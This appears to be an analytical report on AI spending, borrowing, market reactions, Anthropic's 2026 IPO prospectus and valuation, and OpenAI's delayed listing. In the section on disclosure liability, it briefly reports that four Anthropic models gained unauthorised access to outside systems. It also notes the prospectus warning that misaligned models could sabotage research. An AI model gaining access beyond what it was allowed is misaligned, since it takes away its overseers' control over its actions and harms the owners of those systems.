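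Any of these figures would be more informative if developers also published how much computing power they used for experiments, because more chips could produce the same trend as a stronger loop. The best test would be a developer whose computing power barely grew for six months. If its models kept improving at the same rate, the compute bottleneck would look much less serious, but if research slowed despite more AI labour, Naam's view would look much stronger.

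OpenAI's success rates by type of task would test the weak-link argument. A rise from 79% to 95% in monitoring training runs would matter less than a rise from 25% to 60% in serving code. METR could also repeat its evaluation-design task with each new generation of models. Its staff would notice when they started using some of the designs, even if they didn't agree on a capability scale.

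## How investment and borrowing depend on expected progress

Investors and lenders have to pay for chips and data centres long before anyone knows what the next models can do. Data centres take about two years to build, so money committed in late 2026 is a bet on demand in 2028 and later. A widespread belief that AI had reached a plateau could therefore cut off funding even if it was wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to investors and spend much of the money renting computers from cloud companies, the largest of which are called hyperscalers. The hyperscalers buy chips, mostly from Nvidia, and either build data centres or lease them from specialist developers. Venture investors put almost $200 billion into AI companies from January to early October 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round. Four large technology companies now spend about twice that amount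 on buildings and equipment each quarter.

### Capital spending

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compiles the four companies' spending and plans from their third-quarter results. The cash-flow figures come from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
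|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | –$33.5bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4bn | –$9.1bn | $195bn–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | about $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | –$2.1bn | $135bn–145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | –$26.1bn | $720bn–740bn |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned total is nearly three times what they spent two years ago. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calculates that adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion. Some of this spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

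Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a cut in spending does not always reflect doubt about AI progress.

### Bonds, private credit and promises to pay

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their expansion from earnings, but this year they have become some of the world's largest borrowers. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts Amazon's bond sales at about $99 billion, Alphabet's at $80 billion, and Meta's and Oracle's at $25 billion each. Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold some of this debt.

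Estimates of total AI-related debt depend on what is counted. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) reports $599 billion issued worldwide by 29 November, against $226 billion in all of 2025. The US Federal Reserve counts more than $680 billion by October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Fed uses a different definition and leaves out some private placements, so neither figure is a subset of the other. 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* cites a narrower Bloomberg count, which covers only bonds from cloud companies and data-centre developers. That total had reached nearly $368 billion by late October, more than six times the figure a year earlier.

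Some of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. These deals are hard to track, and the Fed thinks they make the industry's true debt difficult to measure.

The largest obligations don't count as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Fed's findings on seven companies, the four above plus Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle. They have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and taken on more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The Fed warns that these sums are not comparable with debt, because they are maximum amounts spread over many years. Much of the money would also buy capacity that the companies can use.

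Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas, for example, should cost about $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to invest 20%, or $8.2 billion. Others supply the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent from 2028 on one site and 2029 on the other. The lenders rely on that rent, and Meta avoids borrowing the full cost itself.

Brill is fairly relaxed about the hyperscalers' debt. It has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) have risen by $323 billion. Just over a dollar of new debt per dollar of new annual earnings is modest by most standards. But EBITDA excludes depreciation, which accounts for chips wearing out or becoming obsolete. Alphabet says that 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years.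 If the same share of $200 billion went on such equipment, its depreciation would add about $22 billion a year to the costs that EBITDA excludes.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in the businesses that buy from them. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and OpenAI buys computing power from Amazon and uses Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia had announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres. The chip maker AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire a large stake in AMD as OpenAI bought its chips.

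Another form of support is a residual-value guarantee. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $10 billion to buy chips, and the chip maker guarantees that they will still be worth $4 billion in three years. If they sell for only $1 billion, the chip maker owes $3 billion. The guarantee makes the loan safer, so the customer can borrow more cheaply and buy more chips. 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) reports the Fed's view that such deals often include equity investments, and that suppliers may be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

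Supplier financing can be sensible because a chip maker knows the market better than a bank does and can help a good customer grow. But if demand for AI fell, the supplier would sell fewer chips just as its shares in customers lost value and lenders called on its guarantees. Supplier-funded purchases also make demand harder to judge, since some of the revenue exists only because the seller provided the money.

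### What each commitment assumes

A technical plateau would hurt some of these investments much more than others.

| Commitment | What it needs | Effect if capability stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a frontier developer | A lead over rivals, or enough growth in use to offset falling prices | Severe if cheaper rivals caught up |
| Data centres meant mainly for training | More or larger training runs and experiments | Owners would have to find other uses |
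| Data centres that serve customers | Enough growth in use to fill them | Small if more people kept adopting present models |
| Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft | Steady profits from cloud services, advertising, retail and software | Probably small |
| Debt of data-centre developers | Tenants that pay rent for the whole lease | Depends on the tenant |
| Loans secured on chips | Customers, and chips that keep their resale value | Mixed |

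A slowdown would have mixed effects on chip loans because rapid progress in hardware makes old chips obsolete. If progress slowed while use stayed high, a four-year-old chip might hold its value better than lenders expect. A supplier could lose money on a guarantee if chip design advances quickly or if demand falls.

Few of the data centres now under construction would pay off if AI use stayed at its current level. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes that its cloud business, AWS, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% in each year would raise annual revenue from about $184 billion, based on $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, to about $360 billion. AI use would have to rise for AWS to reach that, but this could happen with present models if enough companies adopted them.

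Other plans assume that AI models will become more efficient. Meta says that its AI model, Muse, is very expensive to run, but that a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency over the next year would make it profitable once its revenue has grown. That plan could still work if AI capabilities stopped improving, but it needs software engineering to keep reducing the cost of running the model.

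OpenAI's commitments depend most on growth. In late 2025 it had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, or about 13 times its annual revenue at the time. Oracle had a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, so Oracle's lenders were relying partly on OpenAI's prospects. The contracted future sales that cloud companies report are therefore weaker evidence of demand when the customer is a developer that must keep raising money to pay.

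### The funding loop

Doubts about progress can be partly self-fulfilling. If investors expect less from the next models, developers raise less money, and lenders charge higher interest or refuse new loans. Developers then get fewer chips, progress slows, and the slowdown seems to confirm the doubts. Likewise, impressive models attract money for the chips used to produce the next ones.

Some investors and lenders were already more cautious in the autumn of 2026. 董 reports that in October investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents computing power to Meta and others, because they were worried about its growing debt. Investment-grade bonds for US data-centre projects were yielding as much as 7.2%. Brill finds that lenders increasingly want completed buildings, faster repayment and stronger leases. But the wider market had barely reacted, and large companies could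 still borrow for less than one percentage point more than the US government.

Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage, much less than a refusal to lend would. For a $10 billion data centre financed entirely with debt, raising the interest rate from 5% to 7.2% would add $220 million a year. If the centre's costs were split between servers and buildings as Alphabet's are, with servers lasting six years and buildings 20, that would increase the combined cost of interest and depreciation by about an eighth. Buyers short of computing power would probably pay the extra.

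The hyperscalers could keep building even if they could not borrow at all. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about –$200 billion in 2027. If they planned to spend $1 trillion that year, cutting the plan to about $800 billion would roughly close the gap, and they would still spend more than in 2026. This estimate is optimistic, since the companies must also repay old debt, and some of their income comes from AI developers that would be in financial trouble themselves. But it suggests that a credit squeeze would stop the growth in their spending before it caused a collapse. Smaller cloud companies and independent developers have no comparable profits to fall back on.

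Data centres take two years to build, which also slows the loop. Nearly finished data centres will probably open whatever investors think, so a loss of confidence in early 2027 might not reduce the supply of computing power much until 2028 or 2029. By then, the performance of newer models could have shown whether investors were right to doubt progress.

Freezing training compute would roughly halve the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. If lenders stopped funding larger training runs, only the sixfold gain would remain, which is 53% of the former pace on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 30). A year's progress would then take about 23 months.

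A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the software gains too. If the freeze halved the yearly software gain from sixfold to threefold, progress would fall to 32% of its previous pace, and what used to take a year would take just over three. A developer that had to move chips from training to serving paying customers would progress even more slowly.

| Training compute each year | Pace with software gains of 6 times | Pace with software gains of 3 times |
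|---|---|---|
| Grows 5 times | 100% | 80% |
| Doubles | 73% | 53% |
| Stays level | 53% | 32% |
| Halves | 32% | 12% |

If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) followed effective compute exactly, freezing compute without affecting software progress would cut its recent pace of 14 points a year to about 7, close to the pace of models without reasoning. With threefold software gains, the pace would drop to between 4 and 5 points a year. The real effect might be milder for a company like Anthropic, which has been improving its models without very large training runs, provided it kept enough chips for experiments.

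### How markets have reacted to AI news

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, erasing about $600 billion of its value. A week earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and seemed to have cost far less. Investors feared that if progress became cheaper, developers would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. Shares in Apple and Meta, which stood to gain from cheaper models, rose that day. DeepSeek had published its low training cost a month earlier, so the fall probably owed a lot to the sudden popularity of its app and to Nvidia's already high share price. Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% the next day. Spending on chips kept rising, which suggests that cheaper models led people to use more AI.

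**GPT-5 and the doubts of August 2025.** OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August to widespread disappointment, but technology shares fell most sharply on 19 August. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 1.5%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir about 9%. By then Sam Altman had said that investors were overexcited about AI, and a report from MIT had claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Investors feared both slower progress and weak revenue, but the timing suggests that revenue was the greater concern. They were also waiting for a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve, and shares rebounded on 22 August when he hinted at lower interest rates.

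South Korea's KOSPI share index fell 44% over 40 days in late June and July 2026. Investors worried that the big technology companies were earning too little from their data centres and would soon buy less memory. The index fell so far partly because two memory makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, made up more than half of it.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, their worst day since the company went public, although its third-quarter results showed cloud revenue up 103% from a year earlier. Its negative free cash flow alarmed investors, but 第一财经 also points to disappointing advertising revenue, a $5.2 billion payment for a European Union fine, and investment losses that helped cut net profit by about a quarter. The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the sell-off partly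 to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. High government bond yields were also making shares less attractive. In this case, investors feared that revenue, though growing quickly, would not cover AI spending soon enough.

Fears of slower AI progress do not easily explain why US shares were down in November 2026. By 20 November the S&P 500 was 10% below its record, and shares in newly listed Anthropic had also fallen. Worries about AI spending continued, but investors also expected higher interest rates, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November. OpenAI published evidence on 22 November that its pretraining had sped up, yet on 26 November the Nasdaq 100 was almost 20% below its peak.

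Of these episodes, only August 2025 clearly involved doubts about capability, and the market's reaction was modest. We can infer little from this about how the market would react to firm evidence of a plateau. The Korean case suggests that companies selling to the data-centre builders could suffer first and most.

### The bubble argument and its reply

People who see a bubble argue that companies are building far ahead of demand, with borrowed money and through arrangements that few outsiders understand. *The Wall Street Journal* estimated in September 2026 that AI investment was 3.6% of US economic output, compared with 1.1% for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003 and 2.2% for the railways of the 1800s. The Fed also compares the boom with the telecoms investment cycle around 2000, when companies laid much more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed and many went bankrupt.

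Professional investors have become more worried about AI. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that geopolitics and oil were the main concerns in a survey in March and April 2026, but that AI valuations and debt-financed spending were also prominent. Lichtenberg reports that 87% of the 23 people surveyed in September and October named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers.

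The argument against the dot-com comparison is that today's leading companies are already making substantial money. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS grew 39%, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google Cloud 103%. Demand for AI computing power exceeded supply in October, whereas fibre-optic cable sat unused after the dot-com boom. Peter Oppenheimer, chief equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, has argued that profits support the share prices of the large AI companies, and that prices relative to expected earnings are well below those of the dot-com era. The Fed says rising earnings forecasts have lowered that ratio over the past year, but it still considers shares expensive.

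The profits are real, but a building boom makes them look better than they are. When a cloud company buys $6 billion of servers, the chip maker records $6 billion of revenue straight away, while the buyer records a cost of $1 billion a year for six years. Their combined profits therefore look unusually high while purchases keep growing. If purchases levelled off, the chip maker's sales would stop rising while the buyer's depreciation continued to climb.

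Even people who correctly identify a bubble can tell little about when it will crash. Researchers at London Business School and Cambridge trained language models on articles in *The Economist* going back to 1843 and found a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026. On average, reports of a bubble implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time.

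A crash also would not prove that AI had stopped improving. Internet traffic kept growing after the telecoms companies failed, and other firms later bought their cables cheaply and used them for decades. AI servers have a much shorter life than cables, so buyers of bankrupt data centres would get useful buildings and power connections but would soon need to buy new chips.

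## Anthropic's public offering and OpenAI's postponed one

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic thereby gave up most of a private developer's freedom to choose which figures to publish. The prospectus, on a US form called an S-1, is the best evidence so far of how much a frontier developer's income depends on making better models. OpenAI had also prepared to list but has postponed its offering to 2027.

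### Sales, losses and the compute bill

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November. The last column is derived from CNBC's quarterly growth figures, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*.

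| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | 132% | $2.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | 144% | $6.9bn |
| Third | about $17bn | 47% | $5.4bn |

A falling growth rate is normal for a company this large, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second. A plateau in frontier capability doesn't explain this well, since the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic had a rough patch relative to its rivals, because users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth.

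Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor measure of the business's performance. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. This adjustment made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half. Anthropic's operating loss for that half was only $693 million, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

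Anthropic got there because its revenue grew much faster than its computing costs. It spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that these figures include the cost of training new models. That answers the common objection that developers look profitable only if they leave out training.

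The commitment to future compute is much larger. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, cites $637 billion, while Parekh and Mowshowitz put it at about $800 billion. Part of the difference may come from a deal with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

If Anthropic had to pay the $637 billion evenly over five years, it would owe about $127 billion a year. If it spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need annual revenue of about $265 billion to cover that, nearly four times its third-quarter rate of $68 billion. It would reach that level in about three and a half years if revenue grew 10% a quarter, or in less than two years at 20%. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay its bills, though it could grow much more slowly than it does now.

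Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Together with the roughly $81 billion from the offering, that would cover about 20 months of the same compute bill with no revenue. A plateau would probably hurt the share price long before it left the company unable to pay its bills.

### What the prospectus tells investors about progress

The prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, the section in which a company lists what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The prospectus's most widely quoted warnings about the pace of progress are that models could improve faster than the company can develop and test safety measures for them.

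*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. Fast growth alone can produce such a high share, so investors can't conclude from it that customers abandon old models almost at once. Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If customers had kept spending that much on the models they already used, and all the growth had gone to new ones, the old models would have provided only 17% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

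The figure therefore doesn't show that revenue would collapse without new releases. Buyers on OpenRouter leave frontier models for newer rivals within months, which is more worrying for Anthropic, although large companies probably switch more slowly.

Competition from cheaper models is another risk. Fried describes the shares as partly a bet that Anthropic's models will stay good enough to justify premium prices as cheaper alternatives improve. Some rivals may be using Claude to catch up. Anthropic says 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from use that broke its rules. Some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, which means training other models on Claude's outputs. If they are right, some of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were reducing its lead.

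Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in an even more awkward position because they invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue also came through their cloud marketplaces.

**AI-run research is central to the plan.** Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models increasingly build their successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Shareholders therefore have a financial stake in whether AI-run research can offset diminishing returns. Basu reports that Claude led fewer than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, with people supervising. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the prospectus warns that misaligned models could undermine the company's research,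 including its safety research, or introduce vulnerabilities into future models.

Anthropic does not promise investors that it will slow down alone. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other limits on the pace of development must apply across the industry. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

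### The $83 price and the argument over value

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats notes in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune report.

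These figures imply that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $2.17 trillion on 4 December. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in its previous funding round, or 20.5 times its annualised sales in May, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The offer price was about 22 times annualised sales in the third quarter, so most of the increase in value from the spring to the offering reflected sales growth that had already happened.

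Gary Marcus, who has predicted for years that scaling would disappoint, argued in October that the valuations of AI developers were unjustified. He could be right even if capability doesn't plateau, because a company with excellent models can still be worth less than its valuation if it has to share the benefits with customers, suppliers and rivals.

Anthropic's contracts provide some support for such doubts. Many customers pay for what they use and can cut back quickly, while the company must make minimum payments for compute regardless of demand. Its operating margin was 8% in the second quarter, so 8% less revenue at the same costs would have eliminated the profit. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue, so losing one of them could eliminate most of it.

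In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), guest columnist Jason Bloomberg argues that AI may suffer from diseconomies of scale, where each unit of output costs more as the company grows. Anthropic's record so far suggests the opposite, since compute has taken a shrinking share of its revenue. But that share also depends on Anthropic's prices, so it could rise if competition forced them down, even if each answer cost less to produce.

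The case for the valuation rests mostly on how little customers spend today. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. Nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more. Anthropic also points to the more than $40 trillion of economic value knowledge workers produce each year, but Lorica is right that this isn't the revenue available to sellers of AI models.

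The table gives the revenue that buyers of the shares had to expect from Anthropic in the fifth year if they wanted a return of 10% a year for five years, and the annual growth needed to reach it from $68 billion. The calculation assumes that the company would be worth 25 times its annual profit at the end of the five years, and it leaves aside any new shares.

| Profit as a share of revenue | At the offer price ($1.5tn) | At the 4 December price ($2.17tn) |
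|---|---|---|
| 10% | $966bn (70% a year) | $1,400bn (83% a year) |
| 25% | $387bn (42% a year) | $560bn (52% a year) |
| 40% | $242bn (29% a year) | $350bn (39% a year) |

Growth of 42% a year would be slow compared with Anthropic's recent growth, but very few companies have sustained that rate for five years from so large a base. The profit margin matters just as much. If competition kept it at 10%, Anthropic would need almost a trillion dollars of annual revenue to justify even the offer price. In June, Rolfes (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, describing the quality of the business as confirmed and its price as pending.

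The valuation is therefore defensible if Anthropic keeps both its fast growth and a healthy price premium. If it lost the premium alone, Marcus would be right about the valuation, even if he were wrong about the technology.

### Why OpenAI is waiting

OpenAI says it postponed its offering for safety reasons. In September, Sam Altman ruled out an offering in 2026 and told Fortune that the company would not rush. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes him calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links the decision to growing concern about the pace of AI development.

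In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may have decided the matter in September, but OpenAI was apparently considering a delay before Altman publicly gave that reason.

Investor demand has since weakened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI sought $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when interest fell short. The press reported in October that OpenAI had cut its revenue projections, and Fortune reported in December that the company's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

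No published evidence shows that OpenAI postponed its offering because it knew sales would disappoint, though the timing is consistent with that explanation. The lower fundraising target and the reports about revenue came after the decision, and OpenAI may not have foreseen either. Its $1.25 trillion target is also above the $1 trillion that Altman was reportedly waiting for, though OpenAI may not reach it.

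A technical stall is unlikely to be why OpenAI postponed its offering. Its pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, and its GPT-6 Astra set a new high on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September. OpenAI's models seem to have improved while its commercial prospects became less certain. Investors who hesitated over OpenAI also bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, which suggests they doubted OpenAI or its price more than AI progress in general. Anthropic's offering may also have left them with less money to invest elsewhere.

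### How a listing changes what a developer can say

US securities law restricts publicity before an offering to keep companies from stirring up demand before investors can read a prospectus. When Anthropic announced its confidential draft in June, its notice gave neither a price nor a number of shares. Anthropic (2026) cites Rule 135 of the Securities Act, which allows such limited notices. The company then had to make its full filing public at least 15 days before it began a road show, the round of meetings at which a company and its banks promote the shares.

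Under these limits, companies can still publish ordinary factual information about their products. In the week of its June notice, Anthropic described how fast its models were advancing and, as Fortune (2026) reported, urged an industry-wide pause. But the rule that protects factual statements by companies not yet listed does not cover forecasts. An optimistic forecast about next year's models could lead the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to delay the offering.

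The prospectus carries the strictest liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if it contains a false or misleading statement of material fact, or omits a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless, as they would in an ordinary fraud case. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

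For example, if a misleading statement came to light and Anthropic's shares fell to $60, buyers in the offering could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for all 980 million shares. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

A company's forecasts have less legal protection in an initial public offering (IPO) than they do once it is listed. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a safe harbour that shields many of a listed company's forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if suitable warnings accompany them, but it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. An older SEC rule gives some protection to forecasts in a prospectus if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Courts may also dismiss claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings.

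A lawyer would therefore advise a developer to say little in its prospectus about how capable its next models will be, and to warn about nearly everything. The State of AI, a commentary site, gives Anthropic's risk factors more weight than its earlier public warnings because the company is legally liable for them. That is partly right. A company can face legal trouble if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility, so Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems is strong evidence that they did. But the law rarely punishes a company for warning too much, so the length of the list is little evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks each danger is.

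The same reasoning applies to a plateau. Anthropic would have run a serious legal risk if it had told investors that better models were central to its business while hiding clear internal evidence that its models had stopped improving. Its confidence is modest evidence that it knew of no stall in November 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, because a company isn't liable for failing to disclose what it could not have known.

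Reporting regular results after the offering adds to the pressure on Anthropic. Listed US companies usually report every quarter, and SEC rules stop them from giving important information to favoured investors first. OpenAI, which is still private, can keep a bad quarter from the public unless it leaks. If Anthropic held back a model for safety testing while rivals released theirs, any lost sales might soon show in its results. Parekh also expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's newly public margins when setting its own prices.

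Anthropic's founders can resist that pressure better than most managers. They hold 50.1% of the vote on shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, appoints a majority of the board. Public shareholders can't force a faster release schedule, but they can sell, which would make fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares.

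### What the share price can reveal

A share price reflects expected profit, which depends only partly on technical progress. In the calculation above, the rise from $83 to the 4 December price could mean that investors raised their forecast of annual growth from 42% to 52%. It could equally mean that they expected the same sales but a profit margin of 36% instead of 25%. Neither explanation requires investors to have changed their view of how fast models will improve.

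Faster progress could even lower the share price if all the leading developers improved together and had to charge less. Very capable models could also bring tighter regulation or government control. Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

A high price doesn't show that investors think success is likely, either. A company with a 20% chance of being worth $7.5 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of $1.5 trillion. Investors could pay Anthropic's offer price while believing the company would probably fail.

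The first weeks of trading are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares in the offering, so trades in a small part of the company set the price for all of it. The shares fell below $83 during a wider decline in technology shares in November. The company's valuation changed by more than 45% between late November and 4 December, far more than anything learned about AI progress in those few days could explain.

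Investors' reaction to the third-quarter figures is more informative because it followed specific news. Parekh reports that after Anthropic disclosed slower revenue growth, some investors began discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion. This suggests they care a great deal about sales growth, but there was no comparable fall in capability to show how they would react to one.

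Other listings in 2026 are even less useful as measures of expected progress. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, but its value also depends on rockets and satellite internet. It rents computing power to Anthropic, so it can profit when a rival's models sell better than its own. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January, are closer to being pure AI companies. But each raised less than $1 billion, and they sell cheaper models, so their shares could rise if progress at the frontier stopped and they caught up.

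## How competition shapes what developers say about progress

A lasting plateau in frontier capability would hurt Anthropic's shareholders and give cheaper rivals such as Zhipu time to catch up, so the two companies have opposite incentives when they describe the pace of progress. A leader that is raising money benefits if investors believe its models are pulling away, while a seller of cheaper models benefits if buyers believe the leaders have stalled, because a buyer who expects nothing better next year has little reason to pay extra. Some companies, such as Amazon, have both incentives. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and on 1 December 2026 it released the weights of Ergo, now the leading open-weight model from a US developer.

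Developers can also gain by saying nothing, since a training method is worth more while rivals don't know about it. They may even gain by understating their progress, for example if they have promised extra precautions once their models pass some threshold.

A motive does not make a claim false. What matters is how much likelier the developer would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on whether a developer's progress is speeding up or slowing down. With some invented but plausible habits of speech, the odds change like this:

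| What the developer says | Chance of saying so if progress is speeding up | Chance of saying so if it is slowing | Outsider's new estimate that it is speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are speeding up" | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Nothing | 18% | 35% | 34% |
| "We are slowing down" | 2% | 15% | 12% |

The boast is still evidence, but it moves the estimate by only 12 points, while the admission moves it by 38.

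### How close the followers are

The pressure on a leading developer depends on how far behind its rivals are. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

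Open models are further behind in some skills. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

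*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight release came after the first closed model on sale that scored at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 days in November, but Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

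Someone selling open models would naturally quote their lag behind closed models in months, because it can look smaller than the same lag in points. The four-month lag Epoch AI reports corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at its recent pace. The two figures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. If the closed frontier jumps from 150 to 158 in January and an open model reaches 151 in May, the open model is four months behind the first closed model to score at least 151, but seven points short of the frontier.

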